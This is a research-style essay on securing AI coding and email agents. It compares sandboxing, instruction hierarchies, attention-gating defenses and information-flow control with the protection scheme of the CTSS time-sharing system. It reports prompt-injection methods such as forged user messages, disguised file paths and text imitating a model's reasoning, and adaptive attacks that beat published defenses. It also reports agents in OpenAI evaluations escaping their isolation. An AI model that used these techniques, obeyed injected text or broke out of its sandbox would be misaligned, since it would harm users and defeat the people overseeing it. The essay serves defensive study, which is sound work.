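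Two other defaults weaken this sandbox. If it cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can set a parameter in its tool call to request a retry outside it. A person or a second model usually has to approve the retry, but in the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs without approval. In CTSS terms, this is a supervisor call that returns the program in normal mode. Users and administrators can turn off both defaults.

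According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on the user's computer can by default write only to the workspace and temporary folders and have no network access. Codex must ask before running anything beyond those limits. A user can also choose a read-only profile or one that removes the local restrictions. OpenAI requires its own staff to use the default or read-only profile and limits network access to a managed list of destinations.

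Both companies also offer versions that run on remote machines.

| | Claude Code, local | Codex, local | Claude Code, cloud | Codex, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Process restrictions, off by default | Process restrictions, on by default | Virtual machine | Container |
| Initial network access | No domains until someone approves them, if the sandbox is on | None | A default list of domains | None while the agent works |
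| Credentials | Readable unless the user hides them | The user can make chosen files unreadable | A proxy outside the sandbox holds the GitHub token | Codex removes configured secrets before the agent starts |

The cloud versions protect credentials better by default. Codex can use a secret while it installs the software a project needs, but it removes the secret before the model begins to act. This is simpler than a proxy, but it doesn't help with tasks that need the secret throughout.

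### Sandboxing the tools or the whole agent

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start. The tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do hooks and local tool servers (separate programs that provide extra tools). If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, the file-reading tool can still open it unless a separate permission rule forbids that. In experiments, Li and colleagues found the opposite gap in Gemini CLI, where the shell carried out a write that the file tool had refused.

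Putting the entire agent in a container or virtual machine closes such gaps, since every tool then has the same outer limits. Anthropic tells users to do this, or use a similar wrapper around the whole process, before they turn off permission prompts. Its Cowork product, which is for people less likely to understand shell commands, originally ran the whole agent in a virtual machine with only a selected folder available.

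But this arrangement puts the runtime in the same environment as the programs it is supposed to control, as if CTSS had run its supervisor in core B. The host is safer, but the agent's own permission checks, logs and credentials may be exposed. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with its inner sandbox off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

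An agent that can write to its own settings file may also be able to change what happens the next time it starts. It could add a hook, which the runtime would run with the user's full access if the user next started the agent without a sandbox. CTSS had to protect the supervisor's files on disk for the same reason. Codex makes its project settings folder read-only, along with the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its records. Anthropic's wrapper blocks similar writes, but on Linux it lists forbidden files at launch, so it misses any project the agent downloads later.

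A user can combine both methods by running sandboxed commands inside a container. Another design keeps the runtime in one environment and runs the tools in another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes a common move toward this separation, which is to "decouple the brain from the hands". Separating the runtime from the tools is the closest of these designs to CTSS's two memory banks, provided that every tool runs outside the runtime's environment.

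### How much a sandbox adds to other checks

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, by the independent researcher Jing (2026), reports an experiment that separates the effect of a sandbox from the effect of checks on an agent's requests. In its design, a planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards. The agent can submit an action as a structured record, with an operation from a fixed list and full file paths, so the gate does not have to interpret a shell command.

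Each approval works only once and applies to the exact contents of the file that will run. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless script and then replace it with a harmful one. When the executor checked the contents again just before running them, the system blocked 90.3 percent of such tampering, up from 61.3 percent.

Jing wrote 313 test cases, including ordinary tasks, openly dangerous operations and disguised attacks. A disguised attack might refer to a protected file by an unusual form of its path, or delete it through Python instead of the normal command. The main results come from the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

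| Configuration | Attacks permitted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the command's text | 51 | 43.6% |
| The four-role design | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same design with an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past all the other checks. The gate has to recognize a forbidden file from the text of a request, and the same file can have many names, but the operating system works out which file a program is opening. Similarly, the 7094 checked the address that a program used, however the program had computed it.

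The complete system also blocked 6 of 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 percent, though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 22 percent. The gate itself blocked none of them. Jing attributes the problem to mismatched rules, since the gate allowed writes to temporary folders that the sandbox did not. Making the two sets of rules match should reduce it.

The percentages apply to prepared actions and don't measure an attacker's chance of success against a working agent. The test starts after a model has produced a dangerous request, which is why direct execution scores so badly. Jing also assumed that the agent would approve any request the gate referred to a person, though a careful person would have refused some of them.

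The 7.7 percent figure is also a prediction, which Jing calculated from a model of how the sandbox behaves. To test the prediction, Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6 percent) took effect. The close match is a coincidence, because the model had not predicted that any of those five would succeed.

Three of those five attacks deleted files inside the workspace, and files left over from the agent spoiled the result of a fourth. The fifth was a real escape that deleted a file on a different drive from the workspace. The sandbox blocked writes outside the workspace on every drive, but it blocked deletions only on the workspace's drive.

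A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox works. Jing ran 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and again with it off. Turning it off allowed 45 attacks that it had stopped, and no attack was stopped only when it was off. All the tests ran on one Windows computer, and the same person created both the attacks and the defenses. Jing also used the benchmark to find and fix four defects, so the final system was not tested on unfamiliar attacks.

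### Whether isolation holds against capable models

A sandbox isolates the code inside it only if that code cannot find and exploit a flaw in the trusted computing base. CTSS users had to find such flaws by hand, but a capable model can search for them itself, and may do so when the sandbox blocks it from reaching an ordinary goal. According to OpenAI's account, summarized in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents in the company's internal evaluations bypassed their isolation in 2026 and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

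Critics of sandboxing conclude that containment will fail as models improve. Modern hosts are much larger than CTSS, which supports their concern. A CTSS program could request only the services on a fixed list of names, and the supervisor that provided them had about 24,000 words of code and data. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, a blog post on shayon.dev, puts the Linux kernel at 40 million lines of code. Programs in ordinary containers can reach a large part of it, and one error in how the kernel reads a network packet can affect every container on the machine. An agent can also study the kernel's public source code and try many variations of an attack.

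CTSS's boundary was small but still imperfect, since an instruction froze the 7094. Even so, a small interface gives an attacker fewer places to look for flaws.

Modern systems can recover much of this advantage by narrowing the interface. A virtual machine moves the complex work of managing files and network connections into the sandbox. The host then only has to provide a few simple operations, such as reading and writing numbered blocks of a disk. A model that takes control of the kernel inside still controls only its own virtual machine, and needs another flaw, in a much smaller program, to get out. In the Firecracker setup Anthropic describes, the virtual machine has no external network connection and can only exchange messages with a proxy on the host.

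*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a related reply, arguing that failures in practice show that protection was incomplete, not that containment is impossible. It adds that designers can tighten a correctly enforced policy without allowing anything it previously blocked, while retraining a model offers no such guarantee. But the paper concedes that containment is hard to build and check when it depends on large, general-purpose services. A narrow connection to a proxy gives little protection if the proxy leads to a complicated service with its own flaws.

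A narrow interface also does not protect the files the agent is supposed to change. A coding agent needs to write to its project, and the user will probably run the result. If the agent has added harmful code and the user runs it outside the sandbox, that code has the user's full access without exploiting any flaw in the kernel or hypervisor.

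## Instructions and data in one context

CTSS separated users' programs from the supervisor and from one another, but it did not separate instructions from data inside a program. Both were 36-bit words in core B, and the protection registers only determined whether an address was within the program's bounds. If a program calculated a number, stored it and jumped to its address, the processor executed it as an instruction.

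Later hardware added the finer distinction because of attacks such as the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program more input than it has room for. The excess overwrites nearby memory, and the processor may then run part of the input as code. The main hardware remedy is the no-execute bit, which stops the processor from running code in a marked region of memory. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, date it to AMD's 2003 processors. Programmers also needed other defenses, including languages that prevent such memory errors, but the bit works the same way every time, whatever the marked region contains.

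An agent needs a similar distinction inside its context, between the developer, the user and whoever wrote the material it reads.

### One sequence for every source

In the weather example, the context contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the forecast, one after another. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. As Pant and colleagues point out, the vector doesn't record who wrote the token, so the word "send" gets the same vector whether it came from the user or a stranger.

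The model then repeatedly updates each vector using the ones before it, in a step called attention. At the position where the model is about to produce a token, the update is a weighted sum:

*w_1* × *v_1* + *w_2* × *v_2* + … + *w_n* × *v_n*

Here *v_j* is a vector computed from token *j*, and the weights add up to 1. The rules, the request and the forecast all contribute to the same total. In the standard design every earlier token has a positive weight, so any token can influence any later output. The agent needs this influence to copy the forecast into a spreadsheet.

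A memory check therefore cannot detect a prompt injection. When a CTSS program tried to access memory outside its bounds, the processor could detect the forbidden address. In a prompt injection, no address is out of bounds. The runtime has put the web page where it belongs, the model reads tokens it is supposed to read, and the output is a well-formed tool call.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes a similar contrast with an older attack on databases. His post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, appeared on the NCSC's website on 8 December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program pastes them into its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never interprets the contents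 as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

### How models tell sources apart

Runtimes label the parts of a context with special tokens that mark where the system's rules, the user's message or a tool's result begins. Outsiders usually cannot produce these tokens. But the labels are also input to the model, and they have an effect only to the extent that training has taught the model to behave differently after them.

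Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models track these labels. They placed the same neutral web text under system, user, reasoning, answer and tool labels, and trained a simple classifier to identify a token's label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the label.

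The researchers next applied the classifier to 200 real conversations in each of four models. When they put users' messages under the tool label, the writing style outweighed the label, and the classifier still gave the messages a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text and at most a 20 percent probability of being tool text. Plain statements about who wrote the text also had an effect. The classifier gave injected commands an especially high probability of being user text when a web page introduced them as the user's own words.

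This confusion predicted which attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts, an agent summarized a web page containing a command to upload a private file. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group where the command looked least like user text and 70 percent in the group where it looked most like user text. Some of this difference might come from how persuasive the surrounding text was.

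A second experiment gives better evidence that style is a cause. In chat tests, the researchers added text resembling the model's own reasoning to harmful requests, and 61 percent succeeded. When they reworded that text to remove the style but kept the same arguments, success fell to 10 percent. All four models in the classifier tests had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

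### Training models to rank their sources

Early attempts to build a boundary into the model relied on training. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared existing models to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode. For the remedy, they pointed to operating systems' privilege levels and cited, among other work, a 1965 paper on Multics that Corbató co-wrote.

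Their hierarchy ranks the developer's system message above the user's messages, and both above tool results. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, as when a user asks a car-sales assistant to speak Spanish. When the two conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse. Defense against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63 percent, but the model also refused some harmless requests.

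A related method gives untrusted data its own message type. *SecOPD* (2026) describes how developers insert simulated injections into these messages and train the model to use the data without following any instructions in it. StruQ (short for "structured queries") and its successor SecAlign work this way. Each SecAlign training example includes one answer that follows the user's instruction and one that follows the injection, and training teaches the model to prefer the first.

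Researchers have continued to refine this training in 2026. *SecOPD* has a model answer a prompt that contains an injection, then scores every token of the answer, including the reasoning, using a copy of the original model that is given the same prompt without the injection. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* extends the hierarchy to five levels and takes into account how serious each violation is.

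### Attackers who adapt

Developers mostly tested such defenses on fixed lists of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get harmful answers. They used several kinds of automated search and held a competition with more than 500 participants. Attacks succeeded over 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although developers had originally reported success rates near zero for the majority.

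The trained defenses did no better than the rest. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, the most recent version, 2 percent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time. The attack on StruQ worked in every case the researchers tried. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against two simpler defenses, which marked the trusted text or repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, from as low as 1 percent to above 95 percent.

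Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to defeat each defense and used plenty of computing power. Their results therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve, and an attack from an ordinary malicious web page would probably succeed much less often.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern from more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. An automated attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that depended on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Its task was easier than checking an agent's actions would be, since the developer presumably knew which secrets to look for.

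### Marking data inside the model

A more direct approach is to change how the model represents or reads untrusted text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the vectors that the model looks up in its first step. If the runtime passes a token to the model as data, the model splits the token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The word "send" then has one vector in an instruction and another in a web page. The runtime chooses between them based on where the text came from, so nothing a stranger writes in the page can change the choice.

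Zverev and colleagues applied this to models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using ordinary instruction training with no examples of attacks. They measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the first case and ignored it in the second. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one injection benchmark and from 45 to 36 percent on another.

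The rotation caused at least part of the gain. When the researchers gave the injected words unrotated vectors, a model followed the injections almost twice as often. But they tested only single exchanges, not agents that call tools repeatedly, and they used only fixed attacks.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a newer design that changes attention instead. A model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. The design gives every head a small set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its weights for trusted text, untrusted text and labels. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the user's request and an injected command. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request's share rises from 50 to 91 percent and the command's falls to 9 percent. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted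 text normally, so the model can use the information in it.

Training changes only the gates, of which Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 46,080. Shilov and colleagues compared the result with SecAlign, first with fixed attacks and then with attacker models they had trained to write injections against particular targets. The table gives the attacks' success rates and, for the trained attackers, shows only the best one's result.

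| Model and attack | No defense | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained attackers | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed attacks | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained attackers | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Someone who tested GPT-OSS-20B only with fixed attacks would have concluded that it needed no defense. The best trained attacker also succeeded 36 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model.

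The 10 percent figure may be too low, because the attacker that trained against Heads of Security had few successes to learn from. An attacker that trained against SecAlign did better. An attack that used full access to the model's internals was much more effective, reaching a 50 percent success rate against Heads of Security with roughly three times the computation it needed against the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attacks that need more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography, from those that need a few days on ordinary hardware. Tripling the computation for an attack that takes a few days does not put it out of reach.

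These defenses can also make a model less useful:

- Heads of Security reduced the share of tasks that Llama completed on one agent benchmark from 33.7 to 18.3 percent, although it matched or nearly matched the undefended model on the others.
- It also reduced how often GPT-OSS-20B reported an injection when asked to look for them, from 11 to 3 percent.
- SecAlign lowered Llama's accuracy on a knowledge test with worked examples from 56 to 16 percent, often because the model answered one of the examples instead of the question.
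- ASIDE left GPT-OSS-20B almost unable to call tools, so it completed at most 10 percent of the tasks on any agent benchmark.

### Whether the separation can be complete

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, ask whether anyone could build memory protection on a no-execute bit that worked only with some probability. They consider a check that is right 99 percent of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failures can do better than chance.

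*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defenses that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Its evidence is the record of past failures, including earlier failures to protect image classifiers. That record is a good reason not to depend on such a defense, but it does not prove that every future design will fail.

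Pant and colleagues attempt a proof. Suppose that a detector has to decide from one of the model's internal vectors whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, and that both are equally common. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

(1 − *D*) / 2

where *D* measures how different the two sets of vectors are. *D* is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a *D* of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5 percent of the time.

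In a standard model, the first vectors must overlap because instructions and web pages share words. The proof only assumes an overlap for the later vectors, which also depend on the surrounding text. ASIDE avoids the overlap in the first vectors, since a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data there. The model still did not ignore every injection, so a model can have information about a text's source without always acting on it.

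Pant and colleagues also argue that training cannot guarantee the same decision for every version of a request, because an attacker can express it in endless ways, including in code or with meaningless text added, and training covers only a finite number of them. Training could still keep the success rate of such attacks low.

The theorem excludes designs that structurally prevent untrusted text from affecting decisions such as whether to call a tool. Heads of Security comes close to such a design because text cannot change its own trust label, but its gates never close completely. Shilov and colleagues say that no finite set of tests can establish security, and they present their method as one part of a broader defense. The measured gains are real but compatible with the conjecture, since a defense can stop most attacks and still fail against a persistent attacker.

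### Instructions that an agent should follow

A perfect boundary would also block instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. Tool documentation, for example, has to change an agent's behavior for the agent to learn to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarizing a software issue, learns from the page that the issue depends on another, and decides to summarize both, which the user would probably welcome. But Kim and colleagues list tool names and descriptions among the places where attackers hide instructions, so the agent cannot trust every tool's documentation.

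Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads code from another site, but they usually know the address the code came from and can confine it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that when an agent reads instructions during a task, their source is hard to establish and any confinement inside the model is at best probabilistic.

Wallace and colleagues accepted this trade-off. They trained their model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result, though they acknowledged that a page may contain legitimate instructions, such as where to click for a sports score. They thought that extending this rule to all lower-ranked text, including users' messages, would greatly damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

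Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data is often the wrong goal. Suppose someone emails a request for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The important question is whether the approval is genuine. If the agent ignores the statement because it came in an email, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

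They tested this with an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. The emails invited an automatic reply, and some said the assistant already had permission to send one. Llama-3.3-70B sent an unauthorized reply in 50 to 54 percent of cases. The SecAlign version did so in 85 to 88 percent, even though its developers had trained it to resist injections. In a separate test against Claude Sonnet 4.6, an attacker model revised its emails until they worked, often by forging an earlier message from the user. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of cases, compared with less than 1 percent for the original emails.

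Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue more generally that if a genuine email and a forgery look identical to an agent, it must treat them the same way. An agent that acts on such emails with probability *p* obeys the forgery with probability *p* and wrongly ignores the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error increases the other. The agent can tell the emails apart by verifying a signature or asking the user, but not by better separating instructions from data.

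The separability premise thus fails within a single context, but it can still hold between contexts. A runtime can have the model summarize a stranger's web page in a separate context, without access to tools or the user's private data, much as CTSS gave each user's program its own memory. If the runtime then copies the summary into the main context, any instruction that survived in it can still influence the agent.

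## Permitted requests that do harm

One Friday afternoon in 1966, CTSS typed out every user's password to anyone who logged in, instead of the usual short message of the day. The staff kept both the message and the password file in the system directory, and a fault in the text editor had mixed them up.

Corbató explains that CTSS originally let only one person at a time work in a directory. The system programmers, by then about a dozen, found this a bottleneck and persuaded him to make an exception for the system directory. They overlooked that the editor depended on the old rule. It kept its working copy of a file under a name that never changed, so two people editing in the same directory shared one working copy. That afternoon, one person was editing the password file while another was editing the message of the day.

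The surviving accounts differ in detail. Corbató recalls that the passwords appeared for 15 or 20 minutes, until a user telephoned the administrator. In the anniversary volume he edited with Walden, Van Vleck writes that Bill Mathews noticed the passwords and froze the machine with `XEC *`. Saltzer (1975), in *Case Studies of Protection System Failures*, writes that the password list appeared after the message instead of replacing it. All three blame the editor's working copy.

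The memory protection worked as designed. One person had permission to edit the password file, another to edit the message, and the login routine to type the message to everybody. The authority premise is that a supervisor can judge a request by who is asking and what they ask for. Every request here was judged correctly on that basis, but the staff still had to spend the next twelve hours changing everyone's password.

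Allan Scherr obtained the same file on purpose. His simulations needed far more computer time than the roughly four hours he was allotted each semester. While he had permission to modify the supervisor for his measurements, he added code that let him reset his recorded usage to zero. When the staff withdrew the permission, he needed another way to get access. CTSS would print a file for anybody who submitted a punched card with an account number and a file name, and the card gave no evidence of who had submitted it. Late one Friday night Scherr submitted a card for the password file, and he collected the printout early the next morning. He dates this to the spring of 1962, but he also says his measurements were over, which makes 1965 more likely.

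### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988) named a related kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy*, using an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. One of Tymshare's compilers recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed the name of the company's billing file, which happened to be in the compiler's directory. When the compiler tried to open that file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

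A confused deputy is a program that acts for someone else but uses its own authority where it should use theirs. In one example, a compiler had the right to overwrite a billing file, but its user did not. The compiler could not specify to the operating system which of the two authorities a request relied on.

Hardy shows why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to put output there. It could check for the billing file's name and refuse to write to it, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and the staff could add more. Tymshare introduced a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

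Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

At Tymshare the rules permitted the damage, but CTSS also had failures in which the supervisor let users do what its rules forbade. In the first version of CTSS, a program reading its user's file directory received an index from the supervisor after each entry and had to return it to get the next one. Saltzer reports that a curious user printed the index and thought it looked like a disk address. He tried address zero, which led him to the system's key files and eventually to the passwords. The supervisor could have prevented this by keeping the index in its own memory, without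 any information about the user's purpose.

People can be confused deputies too. CTSS let users send messages to the machine's operator, and the supervisor printed a warning above each one to show that it came from a user, but it did not limit a message's length or content. Saltzer describes how a user could start a message with enough blank lines to push the warning out of sight, then add a line that looked like an order from the system to mount a tape or shut down. The supervisor would have handled the message correctly, but the operator, who had the authority to shut down the machine, would have misjudged who sent it. Of the CTSS attacks Saltzer lists, this one most resembles prompt injection.

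### Three permitted calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's mail and send the summary to her manager. The agent can read her mail and files and send messages. One of the messages, from a stranger, asks for a copy of the salary file. If the model follows that request, for the reasons given in the previous section, the runtime receives three calls.

1. Read today's mail. The user may read her own mail, so the call passes.
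2. Read the salary file. She may read that as well.
3. Send the file to the stranger's address. She may write to anyone, so this call also passes.

The agent is a confused deputy because it uses the user's authority for the stranger, who has none. Nobody has forged an identity or escaped from a sandbox, and each call would be acceptable in some other task. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the general point that permission to access a document need not include permission to transmit it.

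Requiring a capability for each file would help only if the agent held few of them. For this task it needs only the mail and the manager's address. Without a capability for the salary file, it could not send that file, whatever the stranger wrote. But somebody has to work out in advance what each task needs, and a general assistant is useful largely because it spares its user that work.

### Labels that travel with the data

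Another approach, information-flow control, attaches labels to data and carries them along as programs copy and combine the data, so that a later check can depend on where it came from. The idea predates AI agents. *SPA* (2026) applies it to agents that persist between requests, and traces the rule for keeping secrets to Bell and LaPadula and the rule for keeping out untrustworthy data to Biba.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label each piece of data with its integrity (trusted or untrusted) and the set of people who may read it. When a model combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece was, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

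Before the agent sends anything, the runtime applies two tests:

- Trusted action: everything that influenced the decision to send is trusted.
- Permitted flow: every recipient belongs to the set of people who may read the data.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a message go out if it passes either test. The table follows the example, assuming that anyone may read the morning's mail.

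| Step | Permission check | Integrity of the context | Who may read the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes her request | None needed | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads the mail | Passes | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads the salary file | Passes | Untrusted | The user and her manager |
| The agent tries to send the file to the stranger | Passes | Untrusted | The user and her manager |

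The last call fails both tests. The stranger's message has made the context untrusted, and the stranger is not allowed to read the file. The runtime blocks the call without having to recognize the message as an attack.

If the stranger's message had asked the agent to send the file to the manager, the call would have passed the permitted-flow test. The injection would have worked, but the file would have gone only to someone with the right to read it. Costa and colleagues point out that this test limits what an attack can achieve but does not prevent the attack.

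Labels would also have prevented the 1966 accident if the editor had preserved them. A label listing the few users allowed to read the passwords would have stayed with them in the shared working copy and the message of the day, so the system would have refused to print them at an ordinary user's terminal.

The same rules can block the user's own request. If one of the morning's messages is a private note from her doctor that only she may read, then only she may read a summary that draws on it. The context is untrusted too, so the summary cannot go to her manager, even if it omits the doctor's note. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem label explosion. Because a model mixes all its inputs, the runtime has to assume that each output depends on everything in the context, and the labels soon become too restrictive to be useful.

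### A plan made before reading the mail

Two designs from 2025 reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. Both build on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the agent writes a program for the whole task before it reads any data.

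1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes three lines of code: fetch today's mail, have it summarized, and send the summary to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the mail in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the mail and writes the summary, which the interpreter stores in a second variable.
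4. Before running the third line, the interpreter checks the policy for sending mail. According to *SPA*, each value in CaMeL has a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the policy applies to these records.

The stranger's text reaches the quarantined model and could distort the summary, so the manager might receive false information. But the text can't add a fourth line to the program, and none of the three lines opens the salary file. CTSS users had this advantage automatically, because a program's instructions were fixed before it read any data, unless the program changed them itself.

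The disadvantage is that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data. Forwarding three emails is data-independent, but "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not, because the agent has to read the list before it can choose what to do.

### How FIDES lets the planner look

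Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to handle more of these tasks. It chooses its actions one at a time, like an ordinary agent, and hides a tool's result only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive.

In the mail example, the planning model calls the mail tool and receives only a variable name, because the messages are untrusted. It can pass this name to other tools without reading the messages. To get a summary, it sends the variable to a quarantined model, which returns the summary as a second variable. The planning model then issues a call to mail the second variable to the manager, and the runtime fills in the text just before sending. The call passes the trusted-action test because the planning model's context is still trusted, even though the summary is not.

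If the planning model needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, which makes the context untrusted from then on and restricts later calls, or it can ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no. FIDES includes the form of the answer in its label, and a policy may accept a yes or no from an untrusted source because one bit of information is too little to carry an attacker's instructions.

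Even a one-bit answer can do harm if it is wrong. Suppose the planning model asks whether an invoice is genuine and pays it if the answer is yes. Someone who writes a fake invoice then only has to make the answer yes to get paid.

Costa and colleagues prove that labels can stop secret data from flowing directly to places where an attacker can see it. The proof does not cover what somebody could infer from the agent's choice of actions. An agent that looks up one public web page if a salary is above a certain figure and another if it is below reveals something about the salary without sending it. Preventing this would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. The proof also does not cover leaks through timing, which are the subject of the next section.

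Both designs trust the user, the planning model and the tools' software. FIDES also trusts tool descriptions, so it does not protect against malicious ones. The data must also have correct labels.

*Agent libOS (2026)* describes a system that works without a trusted plan and instead checks authority and data flows where a program accesses files and services. The tradeoff is that the paper does not claim the system stops untrusted text from redirecting the agent. Models that judge meaning can refuse an action or refer it to somebody else, but they cannot approve one.

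### What the protection costs

FIDES stopped every injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when it had suitable policies. Without the policy checks, practical attacks worked against every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself to stop them.

Variables make FIDES's work more complicated, and with the checks off it completed 6.3 percent fewer tasks than a basic agent. The checks block the basic agent more often because it reads everything directly. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used o1, a model trained to reason at length.

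Kolluri and colleagues report that designs like CaMeL and FIDES can complete up to 30 percent fewer tasks on AgentDojo than agents without such restrictions. They consider the comparison unfair because the protected agent has to finish without help, while the unprotected one takes actions that a cautious company would make a person approve. They propose measuring how many tasks an agent can finish without asking anyone.

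Their own agent, Prudentia, adds planning to FIDES. It gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, and requires the model to explain why it needs to open a variable before opening it. The table gives results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. The approvals are totals for the tasks each agent completed, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed |
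|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Labels thus reduce the work of supervision, because a person has to review only the calls that fail the tests. With fewer calls to review, people might also consider each one more carefully. But Kolluri and colleagues ran their experiment without attacks, and they assumed that a person would approve every call in a successful task and stop any malicious one. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well people stop malicious calls.

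Prudentia can also ask its user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks that each need a consequential call, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, so the user has fewer chances to notice a problem. A user who skims the email and endorses it without noticing a hidden instruction has approved that instruction too.

In another test, on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, injected text diverted basic agents in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the site and model. Prudentia was never diverted and needed no approvals. The user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post. Neither requires the agent to read what strangers have written, so this is the easiest case for a design that hides such text.

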